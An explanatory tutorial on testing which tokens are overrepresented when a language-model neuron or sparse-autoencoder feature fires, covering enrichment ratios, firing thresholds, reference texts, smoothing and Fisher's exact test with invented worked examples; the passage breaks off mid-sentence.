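# Testing which tokens are overrepresented when a neuron fires

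## What it means for a token to be enriched when a neuron fires

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of small pieces, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Interpretability researchers study what the parts of such a network do, and they often describe a part, usually a single neuron, by listing the tokens on which it is active. A token is *enriched* for a neuron if the neuron is active on it more often than the neuron's overall rate of activity would predict. The term comes from genomics, where researchers check whether certain genes are over-represented in a list of interest relative to a background list. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (2025) describes that practice and applies the same arithmetic to words in documents. For a neuron, the list of interest is the set of places in a text where the neuron is active,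 and the background is the whole text.

### Tokens, neurons and firing

Before text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word, so " court" (with a leading space) and "court" are separate entries in the model's vocabulary. A *token type* is one such entry, and a *token position* is one place in a text where a token occurs. Tokens often don't match whole words. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested coffee vocabulary on the model Llama 3.1 8B, and every coffee-related unit they checked that was active on "cappuccino" was active only on the fragment "app".

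Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token position through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an MLP, or feed-forward block, that computes a long list of numbers for the position, applies a simple non-linear function, and combines the results into an update to the model's running representation of the text. Each entry in that list is a *neuron*, and its value at a given position is its *activation*. The activation depends on the token at that position and the tokens before it, so a neuron can be strongly active on one occurrence of " court" and inactive on the next. The relation between a neuron and a token is therefore usually a matter of how often the two occur together.

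A neuron *fires* at a position if its activation there exceeds a stated threshold. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studies OPT, a family of models whose neurons use ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. For those models, "activated" means non-zero. Llama 3.1 uses a smooth function whose output is almost never exactly zero, so the researcher has to pick a threshold and state it.

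The *base rate*, which some authors call density, is the share of all positions at which the neuron fires. It can be zero. Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the largest model they studied, the 66-billion-parameter OPT, more than 70% of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Such a neuron has no enriched tokens in that text, because there are no firings to compare.

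Single neurons can be awkward units of description, since many of them fire in unrelated contexts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a neuron in a small model that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, a vector of activations **x** goes in and the hidden layer computes

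**c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**),

where M and **b** are learned. The output is the sum of the learned directions, each weighted by its own entry in **c**. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of **c**, and the penalty keeps most entries at zero. Each direction is an *SAE feature*, and its entry in **c** is its activation.

Researchers still study neurons as well as SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that tracing a model's behaviour can take no more neurons than SAE features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Counting works the same way for both, because a neuron or an SAE feature has one activation at each position and either fires there or does not.

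### Tokens a neuron fires on and tokens it promotes

Two different lists of tokens can describe the same neuron, and readers easily confuse them because both contain vocabulary entries. Enrichment concerns the tokens in the text where the neuron fires. When it fires, the neuron also makes some tokens more likely to come next and others less likely, and the second list contains the tokens it promotes. To find these, researchers usually multiply the neuron's output direction by the matrix that converts the model's final state into a score (a logit) for every vocabulary entry, then take the entries with the highest scores. This requires no text and no counting of firings. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, displays both, as "top activations" and "top logits".

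Cunningham and colleagues examined an SAE feature that fires mostly on apostrophes. When they removed it from the model's activations, the prediction that fell most was "s", the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's". An enrichment test would return the apostrophe, whereas someone labelling the feature by its effects would choose "s". Taken together, the tokens a feature fires on and the tokens it promotes can also show a meaning that neither list shows alone. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

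How much the lists overlap seems to depend on the kind of unit. Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors, neurons that fire at least 95% of the time when one of a few tokens is present and for which those tokens account for at least 95% of firings. One such neuron in OPT fires on " weather" and its variants. It promotes " patterns" and " conditions" but lowers the score of " weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors similarly lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the opposite for SAE features that fire on a single word. In 89% of these features, the most promoted token is also the top activating token, compared with 12% of other features.

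These results are probably compatible. A neuron's output direction is a change that the layer makes to the running representation, while an SAE feature can be a direction within that representation, which in early layers still largely encodes the current token. Depth also matters. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 SAE features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The overlap between top activating tokens and promoted tokens tended to be high in the first half of the layers and close to zero in the last third.

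Even a high overlap can mislead. One of Arad and colleagues' early features fires on " primary" and has " primary" at the top of its list of promoted tokens. Yet when they amplified the feature strongly, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as though continuing from the word "primary". A list of tokens for a neuron is therefore hard to interpret until its author states which kind of list it is.

### The two-by-two table and the enrichment ratio

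In an invented text of 1,000,000 positions, a neuron fires 10,000 times, a base rate of 1%. The token " court" appears 400 times in total, whether or not the neuron fires, and this is its *occurrence count*. The neuron fires on 120 of those occurrences. These four counts determine every cell of a table that sorts all positions by whether the token is " court" and whether the neuron fires.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire | Total |
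|---|---:|---:|---:|
| " court" | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Any other token | 9,880 | 989,720 | 999,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The *enrichment ratio* is the token's firing rate divided by the base rate. The neuron fires on 120 of 400 occurrences of " court", or 30%, and the base rate is 1%, so the ratio is 30. A ratio of 1 means that the neuron fires on the token at the base rate, and a ratio below 1 means that it fires less often.

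Many authors start from the other direction and ask what share of the neuron's firing positions the token occupies, compared with its share of the whole text. The answer is the same number. Write N for all positions, F for all firings, n for the token's occurrence count and k for the firings on that token. Then

(k / n) ÷ (F / N) = (k × N) / (n × F) = (k / F) ÷ (n / N).

The left side is the firing rate divided by the base rate. The right side is the token's share of firing positions divided by its share of all positions. For " court" these shares are 1.2% and 0.04%, so the ratio is again 30. In practice, it is often most useful to read the ratio as the observed number of firings on the token divided by the number expected if the token and the firing were unrelated. The expected number is n × F / N, which is 4 for " court", so the ratio is 120 / 4 = 30.

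The maximum possible ratio depends on the neuron's base rate and the token's share of the text. A token's firing rate cannot exceed 100%, so its ratio cannot exceed one divided by the base rate, or 100 in this example. A token also cannot account for more than all of the firings, so its ratio cannot exceed one divided by its share of the text. For a token that fills 5% of the positions, the maximum is 20, even if the neuron never fires on anything else. A ratio of 15 is therefore close to the maximum for that token but would be modest for a rare one.

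The same quantity has several names in the literature. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it relative activation frequency and applies it to groups of features and to categories of token such as nouns and verbs. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) uses the share-over-share form without a neuron. In one comparison, it compares the proportion of planning words among the tokens where a model is most uncertain with their proportion in everything the model wrote. Bricken and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for a feature that fires on Arabic script. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) calls the quantity lift and treats whole summaries as the positions, each of which is either in the high-scoring class or not. Its "base rate" is the share of summaries in that class, which corresponds to n / N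 in the formula above, whereas the base rate of a neuron's firings is F / N.

### Why a list of top activations is not an enrichment result

Published descriptions of neurons often use a simpler method than a two-by-two table. In the standard procedure, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it, researchers run the model over a large dataset, record the neuron's activations, and select examples, mostly those with the highest values. A second language model then writes a description based on these examples. This works to a degree. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, such descriptions were typically better than ones based on promoted tokens at identifying which inputs activate a feature.

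But a list of top examples leaves out the counts needed to tell whether a token is overrepresented. Suppose that 15 of the invented neuron's 20 strongest activations fall on " court". A reader who saw only those 20 would naturally call it a court neuron, because the list omits the 280 occurrences of " court" on which the neuron did not fire and nearly all of the 9,880 firings on other tokens, which make up 98.8% of its firings. The list also doesn't show how common " court" is. If three out of four tokens in the text were " court", 15 out of 20 would be expected by chance.

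Cho and colleagues use a measure of this kind, which they call lexical purity. It is the share of a feature's top 20 activating tokens that are one word or its variants. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, and they support it with separate evidence from removing features and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. But it has the same gap when read as a claim about frequency.

Ronge and colleagues found an SAE feature in Llama 3.1 8B with the automatically generated label "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts". It fires on 96.67% of all tokens. A token's enrichment can be at most one divided by the feature's firing rate, which here is about 1.03, so no token can be over-represented by more than about 3% among its firings. The feature's strongest activations may concern the climate, but the fact that it fires carries almost no information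 about the topic. Computing the base rate would have shown this immediately.

A neuron's top examples also depend on the dataset they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset began with dates and recounted historical events, and those from a collection of novels fitted neither description. The team then gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions in the model's activation space,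 which there was no reason to think meaningful. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but annotators found patterns far more often in top-ranked sentences than in random ones, and no more often for neurons than for random directions.

Dividing by a base rate would not have solved this problem, because enrichment ratios also change with the text, and even a random direction can have enriched tokens. But the ratio makes the comparison explicit by specifying the token, text, threshold and base rate. Another researcher can then repeat it on different text and see whether it still holds.

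### A worked example with more tokens

The invented text contains 20,000 token types. As in most real text, many are rare, with 6,000 occurring once and another 2,500 twice. Here are the counts for " court" and some other tokens.

| Token | Occurrences | Firings | Expected firings | Firing rate | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| " the" | 50,000 | 750 | 500 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| " court" | 400 | 120 | 4 | 30% | 30 |
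| A surname (all 12 firings in one document) | 40 | 12 | 0.4 | 30% | 30 |
| " tribunal" | 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 100% | 100 |
| Each of about 60 types that occur once and fire | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100% | 100 |

The result in the last row can occur by chance, even if the token and the neuron are unrelated. With a base rate of 1%, about 60 of the 6,000 token types that occur once will coincide with a firing by chance, and each will have the highest possible ratio. Sorting by ratio therefore puts them at the top, tied with " tribunal". Sorting by number of firings instead puts " the" well ahead of " court", although the neuron fires on only 1.5% of the occurrences of " the".

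To interpret the table, we need to choose a score for ranking the tokens and decide whether a surname whose firings all come from one document should count as much as " court". We also need to separate " tribunal" from 60 coincidences among 20,000 types, and decide which of the remaining tokens belong in a description of the neuron.

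## Counting firings and choosing the reference text

Before counting 120 firings on 400 occurrences of " court", researchers have to decide how active the neuron must be to count as firing, which strings to treat as the same token, and which text to use for the base rate. These decisions can change an enrichment ratio by a factor of ten, so researchers should make and record them before looking at any list of tokens.

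### Choosing a firing threshold

For ReLU neurons and SAE features, the obvious threshold is zero, because a unit with zero activation adds nothing to the model's running representation. This threshold also needs no tuning, so two researchers with the same text will get the same counts.

Many newer models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, have gated neurons, whose activations can be negative as well as positive. As Gerstner and Schütze explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), such a neuron computes two numbers from the running representation, x_gate and x_in, and its activation is

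Swish(x_gate) × x_in.

Swish, also known as SiLU, is a smooth function that is near zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. Gemma uses a similar function. When x_gate is large and positive, the activation takes the sign of x_in, so it can be strongly positive on one token and strongly negative on another. The neuron adds its output direction to the running representation when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative.

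Researchers often keep zero as the threshold for these models, but the base rate then depends on where they measure the neuron's activation. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the gate value Swish(x_gate) with the full product across text in seven languages. On average, the gate value was above zero at about 25% of positions and the full product at about 50%. The enrichment ratio can therefore reach at most about 4 for the gate value and about 2 for the full product.

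The usual alternative is a percentile cutoff, such as counting the top 1% of a neuron's activations as firings. Every neuron then has a base rate of 1% and a maximum ratio of 100, which makes neurons easier to compare. But one percentile won't suit every neuron. If a neuron responds clearly to something that makes up 0.01% of the text, 99 out of 100 of its "firings" will be noise. If it responds to something that makes up 10% of the text, the 1% cutoff will miss nine tenths of those responses.

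Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, 2025) ran into this problem when they tested ways of scoring descriptions on neurons whose function they already knew. They tuned the threshold percentile on 5% of the neurons and tested on the other 95%. Correlation, which uses the raw activations, separated correct from incorrect descriptions better than the best measure that needed a threshold (an average score of 0.88 against 0.81). They attribute the gap partly to the difficulty of finding one threshold that works for every neuron. A two-by-two table needs a threshold, but a researcher can repeat the count at two or three percentiles and report whether the leading tokens change.

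Tokens that give a neuron strongly negative values need their own count. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose value before the activation function averages −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Its highest values, between 3.5 and 3.9, fall on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". Its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, fall mostly on "is" and "are". A count based on absolute size would mix the two groups and make the neuron appear to respond to verbs in general. A count based on the neuron's output would miss "is" and "are", because this model's activation function, GELU, turns −7 into practically zero.

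Negative values can carry useful information. In an experiment reported in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), clamping only the negative values of a small group of neurons damaged the model's grammar far more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons.

### The Arabic script feature

An early SAE feature, which fires on Arabic script in a one-layer model, shows how much the threshold matters. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in 2023. They scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the whole dataset, and used the score to sort tokens into Arabic and other. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the enrichment ratio is Arabic script's share of the feature's active positions divided by 0.13%.

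| Positions counted | Share in Arabic script | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feature barely active | 25% | 192 |
| Feature active at all (above 0) | 81% | 623 |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | 754 |

The maximum possible ratio is 1 / 0.0013, or 769, so raising the threshold from 0 to 5 takes the ratio from 81% to 98% of its maximum. In the first row, three quarters of the weakest firings are on something other than Arabic, but the ratio is still 192. For rare tokens, the ratio can be very high even if the feature mostly fires on other things, so the share is worth reporting next to the ratio.

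A higher threshold also discards firings, so an association can look stronger while describing fewer of them. Suppose we raise the threshold for the invented neuron until it fires on 1,000 positions instead of 10,000, and 60 of these are " court". The expected number falls from 4 to 0.4 and the ratio rises from 30 to 150, but the new ratio describes only a tenth of the original firings. The neuron now fires on 15% of the occurrences of " court", down from 30%.

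Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter more because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the next-token scores grows roughly in proportion to its activation. They also plotted the feature's activity with each position weighted by its activation, and most of the total fell on Arabic script. This weighting keeps weak firings in the data without letting them dominate.

Arabic script was a convenient case because it corresponds to a definite set of tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), including many of the same researchers, studied a much larger model and found that this method did not carry over to more abstract features. They instead asked a language model to rate how well each text matched the feature's description. Token counts suit features that track particular tokens, but are likely to be of little use for a feature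 such as sarcasm.

### Which strings count as the same token

The exact vocabulary entry is the simplest unit to count, but it can split one word's count across several entries. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that a common word often has four entries, because it can appear with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space. If a neuron treats all four alike, merging them gives a larger and more reliable count.

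However, the same team found neurons that respond differently to variants of a word, for example depending on whether the letters stand alone or begin a longer word. Suppose the invented neuron fires on 120 of 400 occurrences of " court" and on none of 200 occurrences of " Court". Merging them gives a firing rate of 20% and a ratio of 20, which describe neither variant. A sensible compromise is to merge variants by a mechanical rule fixed in advance, such as lowercasing and removing leading spaces, and to keep the separate counts as well.

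Some neurons respond to the preceding token. Gurnee and colleagues found one that fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. In a table of current tokens, it would probably look like a neuron for " and", " but" and other words that tend to follow commas. They then reran their tests for single-token neurons with every label shifted by one position, and found many more neurons of this kind, most often in layers 4 to 6. An enrichment count can use the same shift with almost no extra computation.

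Firings can also be counted by n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens. Voita and colleagues recorded the n-gram ending at each position where a neuron fired, then counted how many different n-grams it took to cover at least 95% of the neuron's activations. They used more than 5 million tokens and examined neurons in the first half of each model's layers, excluding any neuron that never fired. Covering a neuron's activations generally took fewer n-grams in larger models. In the largest models, one to five single tokens were enough for a substantial proportion of the neurons.

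A few tokens can cover most of a neuron's firings without being overrepresented among them. If five tokens made up 95% of a text, they would cover about 95% of the firings of a neuron that fired at random. To count as a token detector in the same study, a neuron must therefore also fire nearly every time one of its tokens is present. In the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, 5,351 neurons qualify.

N-grams are useful when a single token carries too little information. The tokenizer in Bricken and colleagues' model splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the Arabic feature typically fires only on the second. That token is a fragment of a character code that can also occur in other scripts, so the pair is more informative. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that fire on "social security" but mostly not on phrases containing only one of the two words.

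The drawback is that n-grams are rarer than tokens. The invented text has 20,000 token types and so 400 million possible pairs, but fewer than a million places where a pair can occur. Most pairs that do appear will have counts too low to interpret.

### Comparing firing rates across languages

Research on multilingual models uses the same kind of count with a whole language as the unit. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a measure called language activation probability entropy. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded, for each neuron, the share of positions in each language where its gate value was above zero. They then divided these firing rates by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy

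−Σ p′ₖ log p′ₖ,

where p′ₖ is the normalised rate for language k. Entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the total, and at its maximum when all the rates are equal.

If every language supplies the same number of positions, each p′ₖ is the language's enrichment ratio divided by the number of languages, because the base rate for the combined text is the average of the firing rates. For example, if a neuron fires on 60% of French positions and 5% of positions in each of six other languages, its normalised rate for French is 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67, and its enrichment ratio is 7 × 0.67, or 4.7. The entropy is 1.23, compared with a maximum of 1.95 for seven languages (using natural logarithms).

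A neuron that fires on 0.6% of French positions and 0.05% of the others has the same entropy. To exclude neurons that hardly ever fire, Tang and colleagues added a minimum firing rate, set at the 95th percentile of all the rates they measured. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this was 0.515. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the method to programming languages, with minimums of 0.531 and 0.554 in two models. These cut-offs are high enough to exclude a neuron that fires on 20% of French positions and nowhere else, even though it would have the lowest possible entropy.

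The threshold may also partly explain a well-known result. Tang and colleagues found 836 neurons for English in the largest LLaMA-2 model and about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. They suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data. But *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which compares whole distributions of activations, reports that 63–72% of the English neurons it identifies have a negative average activation on English text. Counting positive activations is poorly suited to finding these neurons. The two studies used different models, so this doesn't refute Tang and colleagues' explanation, but it is a reason to doubt their English count.

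Whether a neuron looks specific to one language also depends on which other languages are in the comparison. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. If Swedish had been the only Germanic language in the comparison, those neurons would have looked specific to Swedish.

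### Choosing the reference text

The same problem arises with ordinary tokens. If a neuron fires throughout legal documents, whatever the token, words that are common in those documents will have high ratios even if they have no particular effect on the neuron. We can see this by splitting the invented text into legal documents and everything else, and adding the token " pursuant", which appears only in the legal documents.

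| Reference text | Base rate | " pursuant": firings / occurrences | Ratio | " court": firings / occurrences | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal documents (40,000 positions) | 13% | 26 / 200 | 1 | 117 / 300 | 3 |
| Other documents (960,000 positions) | 0.5% | 0 / 0 | – | 3 / 100 | 6 |
| Whole text (1,000,000 positions) | 1% | 26 / 200 | 13 | 120 / 400 | 30 |

Against the whole text, " pursuant" has a ratio of 13. Within legal documents its ratio is 1, so the neuron fires on it as often as on the average legal token. " court" is still overrepresented, but much less so. Adding the firings expected in each of the two groups gives 300 × 13% + 100 × 0.5% = 39.5. The neuron fired on " court" 120 times, so the stratified ratio is 3.0 instead of 30.

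Both ratios are correct, but they have different uses. The whole text is the right reference for finding out where the neuron tends to fire, and a ratio of 13 for " pursuant" is fair evidence that it tends to fire in legal text. Text from a matched domain is a better reference for finding out whether the token itself makes a difference.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron in a Pythia model that fires on the keyword "return" only in Go code, though many programming languages use that keyword. The researchers discovered this by comparing the neuron's activations on the same token across contexts. A single ratio for "return" over all text would have hidden this difference between languages.

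Matching by domain requires labels. Some datasets record each document's source, and Gurnee and colleagues used such labels together with topics from an automatic topic model. Without labels, a researcher can treat each document as its own group. To get the expected number of firings on a token, the researcher then multiplies the token's count in each document by the neuron's firing rate in that document and adds up the results.

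This controls for topic very closely, but it can remove some of the effect being measured. In a 100-token document where the neuron fires only on five occurrences of " court", those firings bring the document's base rate to 5%, so the ratio there can't exceed 20. A cruder shortcut is to pool only the documents in which the neuron fires at least once. This is riskier because it discards documents in which " court" appeared but the neuron didn't fire, which inflates the token's firing rate.

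Matching within one dataset doesn't show that a result holds in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the activation of a neuron in BERT increased. Between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend in each of four datasets, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering set. A description meant to apply to text in general therefore needs a varied reference text, and preferably separate counts for each part of it.

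### Positions, neurons and tokens to leave out

Language models often receive a special marker at the beginning of a text. Voita and colleagues excluded it when they identified token detectors, because it accounts for most activations of many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to it. Suppose the invented text consisted of 1,000 passages, each beginning with a marker on which the neuron fired. The marker would have the maximum possible ratio, 100, and account for a tenth of all firings. Excluding it from the counts of both firings and positions would lower the base rate to 0.9% and raise the ratio for " court" from 30 to 33.

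The same applies to padding (filler that brings texts to equal length) and to instructions repeated in every prompt. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) handles both by giving each position a weight of 0 or 1 and applying the weights to the firing count and the total. Excluding positions from only one of these counts would distort the base rate.

Removing the marker won't fix every effect of position. Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose firing depends mainly on a token's position in the text, including some that fire only on the first few tokens. Words that often open a document will look enriched for such a neuron. Comparing positions at similar distances from the start would reveal the cause.

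Whether a neuron counts as "dead" (never fires) depends on how much text is tested. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was inactive over 10 million tokens. By that standard, about 2% of features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. If firings were independent, a neuron that did not fire in 10 million tokens could still have a firing rate of up to about 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. Firings cluster within documents, so the true upper limit is higher. It is more accurate to report that a neuron did not fire on a given amount of text than that it has no enriched tokens.

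The test should exclude rare tokens by setting a minimum occurrence count. In the invented text, a minimum of three removes 8,500 of the 20,000 token types, including all of the roughly 60 that occur once and happen to coincide with a firing. It keeps " tribunal", which occurs three times, but a minimum of ten would remove it. The minimum must be chosen before anyone sees the table, because someone who had seen it could pick whichever number gave the more appealing list. It should also apply to occurrences, not firings, because a minimum number of firings would select tokens by the outcome being tested.

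### Why stored top examples cannot supply a base rate

Many researchers have access only to a neuron's stored top examples. From these, they can't calculate most of the counts in the two-by-two table, including the neuron's total number of firings.

Adding some random examples to the top activations helps only to a limited extent. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a common mixture of 25 examples from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 chosen at random. They took a correct description and wrongly labelled extra inputs as matching it, until twice as many were labelled as matches, which should lower a good score. The correlation score fell for 99.9% of neurons with ordinary random sampling, but for only 60% with the mixture. Most of the false matches were among inputs with low activations, which the mixture largely leaves out.

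The random half gives an unbiased but very imprecise estimate of the base rate. " court" makes up 0.04% of the invented text, so 25 random positions would contain it 0.01 times on average.

Top examples also change as the text grows. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron that fired on many unrelated phrases in 300 million tokens of text. In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were the fragment "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". For a firing rate, more text from the same source makes the estimate more precise. Recording firing rates takes little storage, because it requires only a running count of occurrences for each token type and a running count of firings for each pair of token type and neuron.

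## Ratios and significance tests compared

Researchers use the counts of occurrences and firings to score each token. Some use a ratio, which measures how strongly the token and the firing are associated. Others use a significance test, which measures how much evidence the text provides that they are associated at all. The two can rank tokens very differently. In the invented text, " the" has a ratio of only 1.5, but the evidence that the neuron fires on it more than average is overwhelming. A token that occurs once and coincides with a firing has a ratio of 100, but that single occurrence provides almost no evidence of an association.

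### Measures of strength

Three other measures of strength are closely related to the enrichment ratio. The first is its logarithm, which linguists call *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI = log₂ [(k × N) / (n × F)].

PMI is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio (k/n)/(F/N), where, as before, k is the number of firings on the token, n its occurrence count, F the total number of firings and N the number of positions. PMI is zero when the neuron fires on the token at the base rate, and each doubling of the ratio adds 1. Ratios of 2 and ½ become +1 and −1, which makes averages and plots easier to read. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order of the tokens.

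The *odds ratio* compares odds instead of rates. The odds of firing on " court" are 120 to 280, and the odds on all other tokens are 9,880 to 989,720. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 42.9. If a token's firing rate is low, its odds ratio is close to its enrichment ratio. The odds ratio grows faster as the rate rises, because the enrichment ratio has a maximum and the odds ratio does not. This makes the odds ratio useful for neurons that fire often. For a neuron with a base rate of 50%, two rare tokens with firing rates of 90% and 99% have enrichment ratios of 1.8 and 1.98, but odds ratios of about 9 and 99.

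The *rate difference* is the token's firing rate minus the base rate. Multiplying it by the token's occurrence count gives the number of firings above expectation, which is 116 for " court" and 250 for " the". This count ranks " the" higher, although the neuron fires on it only slightly more often than the base rate.

| Token | Enrichment ratio | PMI | Odds ratio | Rate difference (percentage points) | Firings above expectation |
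|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| " the" | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.55 | 0.5 | 250 |
| " court" | 30 | 4.9 | 42.9 | 29 | 116 |
| The surname | 30 | 4.9 | 42.5 | 29 | 11.6 |
| " tribunal" | 100 | 6.6 | infinite | 99 | 3.0 |
| A type that occurs once and fires | 100 | 6.6 | infinite | 99 | 1.0 |

### Why tokens seen once head the list

About 60 types that occur once have a ratio of 100 by chance. About 50 of the 2,500 types that occur twice will also coincide with one firing by chance, which gives them a ratio of 50. Roughly 110 types therefore rank above " court" by coincidence. PMI, the odds ratio and the rate difference don't help, because they also put these tokens near the top.

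The same thing happens with real features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a search for interpretable SAE features in Pythia, a family of small language models. The researchers scored each feature by the highest enrichment ratio among its tokens. A feature that fires on every occurrence of a token gets the maximum score, however few the occurrences. The twelve "most selective" features in their first list had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text. When they ranked features by firing frequency instead, every feature at the top of the list had "the" as its top token.

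They addressed this by requiring at least 60 occurrences, and accepted features with a ratio above 4. This minimum removes the worst cases but doesn't make the ratio reliable. With a base rate of 1%, a token that occurs 60 times has 0.6 expected firings, so three firings give a ratio of 5. Three or more firings happen by chance about 2% of the time, so a researcher who picks the highest ratio among several thousand tokens will often see one this large.

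### Smoothing the ratio

Another solution is to add a constant to the counts, which pulls the ratio towards 1 when there is little data. If E is the expected number of firings, a simple version is

smoothed ratio = (k + a) / (E + a).

With a = 1, this is equivalent to adding 100 occurrences of every token, with the neuron firing on one of them, which is the base rate. The ratio for " court" falls from 30 to 24, and the ratio for a type that occurs once falls from 100 to 2. The ratio for " tribunal" falls to 3.9, below the surname's 9.3. With a = 0.1, " tribunal" and the surname both have ratios of about 24. Nothing in the text determines which constant is right, so a researcher should choose one in advance and report it.

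Many programs add 0.5 to all four cells of the two-by-two table before computing the odds ratio, to avoid dividing by zero. Adding equal amounts to the firing and non-firing cells pulls each token's firing rate towards 50% instead of towards the base rate of 1%. The odds ratio for a type that occurs once is then about 297, still far above the 43 for " court".

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn proposed a more careful version in *Fightin' Words* (2008), a paper on how to find the words that distinguish one political party's speeches from another's. For a neuron, the two groups of words are the tokens at firing positions and the tokens at all other positions. The method begins with a *Dirichlet prior*, a set of imaginary counts that represents what the researcher expects before seeing the data. Each token receives an imaginary count α in both groups, in proportion to its share of a background text.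 If these counts add up to A, the score starts from a difference in log odds:

δ = ln [(k + α) / (F + A − k − α)] − ln [(m + α) / (M + A − m − α)],

where m is the number of occurrences on which the neuron did not fire and M is the number of non-firing positions. The final score divides δ by its approximate standard error, √[1/(k + α) + 1/(m + α)].

The results below use the invented text as its own background and set A to 10,000.

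| Token | Enrichment ratio | Smoothed ratio (a = 1) | Difference in log odds (δ) | Final log-odds score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| " the" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| " court" | 30 | 24.2 | 3.1 | 28.7 |
| The surname | 30 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| " tribunal" | 100 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| A type that occurs once and fires | 100 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 0.8 |

The prior alone doesn't move the rare tokens down the ranking, since δ is still much larger for them than for " court". Dividing by the standard error does, but it also makes the final score partly a measure of evidence, which is why " the" scores almost as high as the surname. The score is also very conservative for tokens with an empty cell. " tribunal" gets only 1.5, which would normally count as weak evidence, even though the neuron fired on all three of its occurrences and the chance of that is one in a million.

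### Fisher's exact test

That probability comes from Fisher's exact test. The null model is that the token's n occurrences could have been at any n of the N positions, with every arrangement equally likely. There are C(N, n) such arrangements, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. To get exactly k firings, k of the occurrences must be among the F firing positions and the other n − k among the N − F remaining positions. The probability is therefore

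P(k) = C(F, k) × C(N − F, n − k) / C(N, n).

This is the hypergeometric distribution. The p-value is the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, so the test adds up P(k), P(k + 1) and so on to the largest possible count. For a type that occurs once and fires, there is only one term, 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.01. For " tribunal", it is

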